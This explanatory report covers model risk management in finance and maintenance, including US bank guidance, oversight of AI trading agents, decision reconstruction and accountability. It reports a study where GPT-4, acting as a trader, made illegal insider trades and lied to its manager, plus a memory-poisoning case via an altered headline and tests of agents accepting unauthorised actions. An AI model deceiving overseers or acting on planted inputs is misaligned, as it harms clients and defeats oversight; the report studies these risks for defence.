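A simpler model makes it easier to see why a score is high. For example, an engineer could work out a score by hand by adding points for a valve's age, its air temperature and its recent slow movements. But a simpler model may be less accurate. The airline's existing model catches 18 of 20 faults a year with about 100 false alarms, at a total cost of about €1.58 million. If the points score caught 16 faults with 120 false alarms, it would cost €2.16 million.

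The points score could still be the better choice if the complex model might have a serious hidden flaw. Suppose the flaw cut the number of faults the model catches to eight and raised its cost to €3.48 million. The points score would then be cheaper on average only if the chance of such a flaw was above about 31%. The airline could also keep the complex model and use the points score to check it.

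| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the method | Wrong assumptions and unsuitable data | A plausible method that fails in practice |
| Tests against outcomes | Inaccurate forecasts | Rare faults, and errors in cases whose outcome nobody learns |
| Monitoring for drift | Changes since validation | Errors present from the start |
| Rival model | Errors that only one of the models makes | Errors that both make |
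| Simpler model | Large errors that contradict the main known causes | Small errors, because a complex model should sometimes disagree with a simple one |

### US bank guidance from 2011 to 2026

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance known as SR 11-7. They told banks to have independent staff assess each model's soundness, outcomes and continuing performance, and to review each model at least once a year. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017.

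The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a bank trade group, later argued that clarifying the guidance would reduce barriers to adopting AI, although it still considered the existing text an effective foundation.

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve attributed the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and 15 years of advances in modelling. It said the new approach should suit each bank's size, complexity and risks. The law firm Davis Polk describes the new guidance as more principles-based.

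The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) should be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. The guidance no longer sets a fixed interval between reviews. A bank may simply identify and monitor a model that matters little to its business. The guidance still advises banks to validate models they buy, even when the supplier keeps the code secret.

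The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. Such guidance never had the force of law, but the new text is explicit about this. A footnote adds that the agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank skipped a validation must therefore show that this was unsafe, which is harder before the model has caused a loss.

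The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to exclude simple arithmetic in spreadsheets and software that follows fixed rules without using statistical, economic or financial theory. SR 26-2 would therefore not cover a bank's order router like Knight's or an accounting system like Horizon. Other rules may still apply to such software, but a bank that validates only what meets this definition could overlook it.

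### The gap for generative AI and agents

The most disputed exclusion is generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect each bank to use its own risk management to decide which controls these systems need. Other kinds of AI remain covered.

Critics say this leaves banks without help where they most need it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must now resolve many concerns about AI agents on their own. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has also asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make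 it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the exclusion, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework. It adds that SR 11-7 addressed the danger of using bad models, while its replacement recognises the danger of not using models at all. This concern is reasonable, since a bank can also lose money by rejecting a good model.

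Rapid technological change is a better argument against detailed technical rules than against broad principles, because a bank can compare an agent's decisions with their outcomes, or appoint an independent reviewer, whatever technology the agent uses. As Ren and colleagues note, UK principles in force since May 2024 already apply to AI models that inform business decisions, and Canadian guidance that covers AI takes effect in May 2027.

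In April, the US agencies said they planned to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

The OCC separately announced a framework on 4 November to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows the wording of a recent executive order and does not mean that the systems are more intelligent than people.

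The OCC (2026) advises examiners to give more weight to the consequences of a failure than to how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

The OCC's framework distinguishes between approving an action before it happens and monitoring a system while being able, in practice, to intervene, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank might also document what an agent may do, which data it may use and when a person must review its work. The law firm stresses that none of this is enforceable.

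Supervisors are asking banks about AI even without binding rules. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators have asked banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

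### Reconstructing a decision from records

A validated system can still make a bad decision. The firm then has to find out why, but an LLM agent's own explanation may be false. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues review, researchers had GPT-4 act as a trader, put it under pressure and gave it inside information. It made the illegal trade most of the time, and when it did, it usually gave its manager a false reason.

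Ren and colleagues therefore ask whether a reviewer could reconstruct a decision from records alone. They illustrate this with an invented case. On Day 1, an agent reads an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", and stores a positive outlook for Nvidia in its memory. It orders 2,000 shares on Day 3 and another 1,000 on Day 5. A loss on Day 9 prompts a review.

The original news feed contains no headline about an upgrade, although the agent's explanation, that an upgrade suggests the price will rise, sounds reasonable. The memory log shows that the agent stored the belief on Day 1 and used it for both orders, so the reviewer knows that both are suspect and that an unrelated bond trade on Day 4 is not. The broker's records also show that the firm bought only 800 of the last 1,000 shares ordered, so it owns 2,800 shares, not the 3,000 in the agent's records.

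A full reconstruction requires five things: the inputs and when they arrived, the agent's stated reasoning, a link between each order and its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human approval or override. The studies that Ren and colleagues classified each recorded at most three of these. The classification is provisional, and it covers published research, so trading firms may keep better records.

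A reviewer can also rerun the decision, but the result may differ even with identical inputs. In a study that reran agents more than 4,700 times on financial tasks, the most advanced models repeated their decisions 50% to 96% of the time. Smaller models repeated theirs almost every time but were only 20% to 42% accurate.

One rerun therefore proves little, so the firm needs many. If the agent buys Nvidia shares in 18 of 20 reruns with the altered headline and in 3 of 20 without it, the headline almost certainly affected the decision. This test works only if the firm can still run the same version of the model, and the supplier may have updated it since.

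Firms should also review trades that don't lose money. In one study of attacks on trading agents, the median loss from a successful attack was zero, so a review of only losing trades would miss at least half of them. US rules require brokers to store electronic records in a form that nobody can alter, or to keep an audit trail that lets them recover the originals. But the rules do not settle whether an agent's prompts, memory changes and reasoning count as records that a broker must keep.

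### What a person can add to automatic checks

A separate program can enforce an agent's permissions better than instructions in its prompt can. Ren and colleagues describe a test with 36 attempts to make an agent take unauthorised actions. An agent without safeguards accepted all 36, and one with rules in its prompt accepted 20. When a separate program checked every order, it blocked all 36 attempts and allowed all eight legitimate orders.

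A program that checks whether a trade is permitted cannot determine whether it is a good idea. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes an LLM agent that has traded at live prices with simulated money since August 2026. Each night the agent reviewed the day's activity and could propose changes to its own trading rules. A program blocked any change that would have given the agent more authority or turned off monitoring of a strategy.

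For the first two and a half weeks, a human operator also had to approve each change from these reviews. The agent proposed six changes, all of which passed the automatic checks. The operator approved four and vetoed two, both of which would have added to holdings of semiconductor shares after their prices had risen. The operator believed the industry was cyclical and it was better to wait for lower prices. Zhang does not report whether waiting led to better returns, so it is unclear whether the operator's judgement was better than the agent's.

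For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly reviews took effect as soon as they passed the automatic checks. The agent made 56 changes, including 19 new trading rules, and the checks rejected none. The operator later removed 11 of the new rules, after a median of eight days. With real money, a bad rule could do serious damage in eight days. But earlier, when changes needed the operator's approval, decisions took a median of 8.8 hours, whereas automatic changes took effect within about two minutes.

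In the most worrying failure, four strategies stayed marked as drafts for days, so the system was not monitoring them and their stop-losses (rules to sell if the price fell too far) were inactive. The agent had made no bad decision, and every screen showed the strategies as normal. The operator found the problem by hand, and the system now labels such strategies "not monitored".

The trial lasted only seven and a half weeks and had one operator, who also co-wrote the paper and explained the vetoes from memory afterwards. People might be more careful with real money, or so anxious that they override good decisions.

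### Can AI check AI?

AllPath's nightly review caught one serious error. A rule was supposed to stop the agent from buying more of a stock once it made up 12% of the portfolio, but the program recorded a 12% holding as 0.12 and compared it with a limit of 12, so the limit never applied. The agent found the mismatch and proposed a correction, which the operator approved.

But language models used as reviewers tend to rate their own output above comparable work by people or other models. If a model chooses between its own analysis and an employee's, the firm may end up with the worse one.

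AI reviewers can also rely too heavily on other software. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in 916 pairs of functions, each with a flawed version and a repaired one. They gave the models notes, some of them false, that appeared to come from a program that analyses code.

When a note falsely said that a necessary safety check was present, the models found a smaller share of the real flaws, by up to 19 percentage points, than they did with true notes about the same code. Notes that falsely said a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. People who have been trained about automation bias have a similar weakness. An AI reviewer at the airline might investigate an alert but accept a note saying that a sensor was working.

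Liu and Gao told the models to treat assurances as claims to verify. Their best instruction worked in one set of tests but failed in another. They had more success with a separate step, in which a model compared each note with the code and the reviewer then saw which notes were wrong. On 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when it received false assurances, and did no harm when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

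The extra step could compare the notes with the code itself, but a model reviewing a forecast that a valve will last another month has nothing to check the forecast against until someone opens the valve or the month ends.

AI is also still poor at finding where a team of agents went wrong. On one benchmark that Ren and colleagues cite, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures, but the decisive step in only 14.2%. They propose that ordinary software keep the records and rerun decisions, an AI auditor select cases and draft findings, and a person approve the findings. This would let a firm examine far more decisions than its staff could read, but Ren and colleagues have not tested the complete system.

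### Who answers for an error?

Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, financial firms assign responsibilities to named senior managers whom the regulators have approved. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulators can take action against the manager responsible for that part of the business, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A manager would struggle to justify never having asked for evidence that a model worked, but does not have to understand all of its mathematics.

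Relying on a supplier is not a complete defence. In 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised the supplier involved in its troubled 2018 IT migration. The case did not concern AI, but managers who rely on a supplier's assurances about a model could face similar questions.

It is less clear what counts as reasonable steps for AI. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised regulators' "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

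A firm could require human approval, but Breeden, the Bank of England deputy governor, doubts that a person can approve every action an agent takes. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each takes one minute to review, approving them all would take nearly 17 hours, and reviewers would probably start approving them out of habit. If only the 20 most consequential actions needed approval, one person could spend 20 minutes on each. For the other 980, the firm would have to rely on preset limits and on checking a sample afterwards.

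The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can monitor them, disregard their outputs, stop them and remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

When the Act was adopted in 2024, most of its high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so companies need to check whether the original date has been amended.

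Like algorithmic trading, maintenance is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the list includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The water company's pump model might therefore count as high-risk if a missed failure could endanger people, but probably not if it only helps reduce repair costs.

The Act leaves aircraft largely to aviation law, which requires an airline to follow a maintenance programme approved by its regulator. The airline can generally replace parts earlier than the programme requires, based on a model's output. But it needs approval to skip a required check because a model has raised no alert, as in Boeing's system for the 787. The airline remains responsible for keeping its aircraft airworthy even when a contractor does the maintenance or a supplier runs the model.
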